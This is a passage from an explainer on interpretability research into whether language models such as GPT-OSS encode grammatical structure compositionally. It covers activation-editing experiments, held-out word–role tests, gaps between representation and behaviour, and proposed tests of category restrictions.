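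Editing only the moved word's position worked much less well, although it was nearly enough for replacing one word with another. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over many positions. The successful edits rewrite all of them, so they don't show how GPT-OSS spreads the information by itself.

An edit might also succeed by changing a word's place in the sequence without affecting its grammatical role. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared two moves:

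- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both, "popular" moves from the fifth word to the eighth, but the grammatical roles differ. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should work equally well on the other. The table gives the range of success rates for moves in both directions.

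| Task | Phrase modifying a noun | Edit matches the structure (%) | Edit matches only the word order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | 94–100 | 0–3 |
| Passive | Relative clause | 99–100 | 0–53 |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | 100 | 0–7 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | 98–100 | 4–61 |

Word order can't explain the results for prepositional phrases. With relative clauses, edits that matched only the order still worked up to 61 percent of the time, so GPT-OSS may use both order and structure there.

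### Word–role pairs missing from the fit

DISCOVER could also succeed by learning a separate vector for every pair of word and role, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object", without learning a general way to combine them. McCoy and colleagues therefore removed certain pairs from the data used to fit the approximation, then tested it on sentences containing them. If the approximation captured which words were missing but not their positions, it would put them in the right order by chance half the time with two missing pairs and once in 120 times with five.

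With five missing pairs, the approximations for three language models scored zero at first. After the researchers added a penalty that favoured compact filler and role vectors, accuracy rose to between 86 and 90 percent. With two missing pairs, accuracy for GPT-OSS was at least 94 percent on five of the tasks but only 43 percent on arithmetic. These figures come from the examples used to choose the strength of the penalty. On separate test examples, the approximations again scored well above chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

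So the activations for "scientist" as a subject can largely be predicted from those for "scientist" in other roles and for other words as subjects. But these pairs of word and role were missing only from the approximation. GPT-OSS had presumably read about scientists as subjects many times, so the test does not show that it could handle a word in a role that was new to it.

### When representation and behaviour come apart

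Networks often mishandle familiar words in new grammatical roles. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks learned to translate sentences into logical formulas. If "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. A network that categorized "hedgehog" as a noun should avoid these mistakes, since a noun that can be a subject can normally be an object too.

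McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional activations only for combinations that appear in its training data. They compare this to word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Training may arrange the four vectors this way, but if "queen" never occurs in the training text, training won't move its vector to the right position.

Dhar and colleagues found a similar gap between representation and performance in twelve models from four families. Readouts of the activations did better than chance on all three of their adjective–noun tasks and varied much less between models than performance did. On the task with pairs like "alleged thief", LLaMA-2 7B's score fell from 78 to 18 after it was trained to follow instructions.

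Some of this variation may come from how the models gave their answers. Five of the twelve scored exactly 33.33 on the "red vehicle" task. A model that always gives the same answer would get that score on this measure if the two possible answers were equally common. Dhar and colleagues also did not edit the activations, so they could not tell whether the models used the information.

A model can also complete a two-step task correctly without a detectable intermediate result. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. They looked for the intermediate result by converting middle-layer activations directly into scores over the vocabulary. When Llama 3 3B solved the antonym task, the English antonym usually appeared before the Spanish answer. When it correctly gave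 the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear.

The presence of an intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). It depended more on how well a single shift in the space of word vectors could lead from the question to the answer, and the model tended to skip the intermediate step when such a shift fitted the task well. Models also often failed to combine steps they could do separately. When Llama 3 got each step right, it still got the combination wrong 72 percent of the time at 1 billion parameters and 39 percent at 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did so 18 percent of the time.

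*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) cites earlier research in describing compositional representations as necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour. The hedgehog errors fit the claim that they are not sufficient. The film director results cast some doubt on whether they are necessary, at least for individual answers, although the model might have encoded the director in a form that Khandelwal and Pavlick's method missed.

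How a model arranges information may matter more than whether the information is present. In image models, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that decodable features alone were not enough to handle new combinations, but features that combine by addition made this possible. For language, *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how accurately one can derive a phrase's representation from those of its parts. Low error distinguished models that had learned compositional structure from those that relied on memorization.

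Moisio and colleagues trace some failures to the training data. In one test, small transformers were trained on sentences where phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects, then tested on sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned". Both "the pizza" and "the pizza in the oven" are noun phrases, so either can be a subject, but transformers in earlier studies had often failed on such sentences. The small transformers did better after training on more ways of building a noun phrase. In these experiments, that variety helped about equally with new words and new structures. A model may therefore need training on many kinds of noun phrase before it treats them as one category.

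### Would a role refuse the wrong kind of word?

A role is a position in a particular sentence, such as subject or object, while a category determines which words can occupy it. The edits that McCoy and colleagues describe put words only in positions that their category allows. "Clever" moves from one adjective position to another, and one noun replaces another. The success of these edits shows that GPT-OSS combines words with positions in a structured way, but not that it would fail to combine a position with a word of the wrong category.

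The tensor product itself would not prevent an invalid combination. If "arrive" is (2, 5), binding it to the object role gives a table with rows (2, −2) and (5, −5), just as binding a noun would. If GPT-OSS restricts what can be an object, the restriction must come from how it learned to produce or use these combinations.

The missing test would put a word of the wrong category into a role. In "The spy helped the poet", a researcher could subtract "poet" as object noun, add "arrive" in the same role and ask the model for the passive. The same edit with "astronaut" would show whether the procedure works for nouns. The researcher could also try a noun that never appeared as an object in the data used to fit the approximation, to distinguish ungrammatical combinations from unfamiliar ones.

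| GPT-OSS's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "The arrive was helped by the spy" | The role accepts a verb, at least in this task |
| "The arrival was helped by the spy" | The category restricts the role, and the model adapts the word to fit |
| "The poet was helped by the spy" | The model rejects the new word, or the edit left too much of the old one |
| A garbled sentence, even with "astronaut" | The edit damages the model |

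The passive test might be too easy to pass, however, because a model that reads "The spy helped the arrive" in ordinary text may copy the error into its answer, as a person following the instruction might. The researcher would first have to check how the unedited model responds to that text, and could add a comprehension question such as "Whom did the spy help?"

Transitivity allows a finer test because "arrive" has no passive. The researcher could keep both nouns and replace "helped" with either "thanked" or "arrived" in the verb role. If the verb's category governs the composed meaning, GPT-OSS should give "The poet was arrived by the spy" a much lower probability than "The poet was thanked by the spy". The difference should be about as large as when those verbs appear in the text and the model is unedited.
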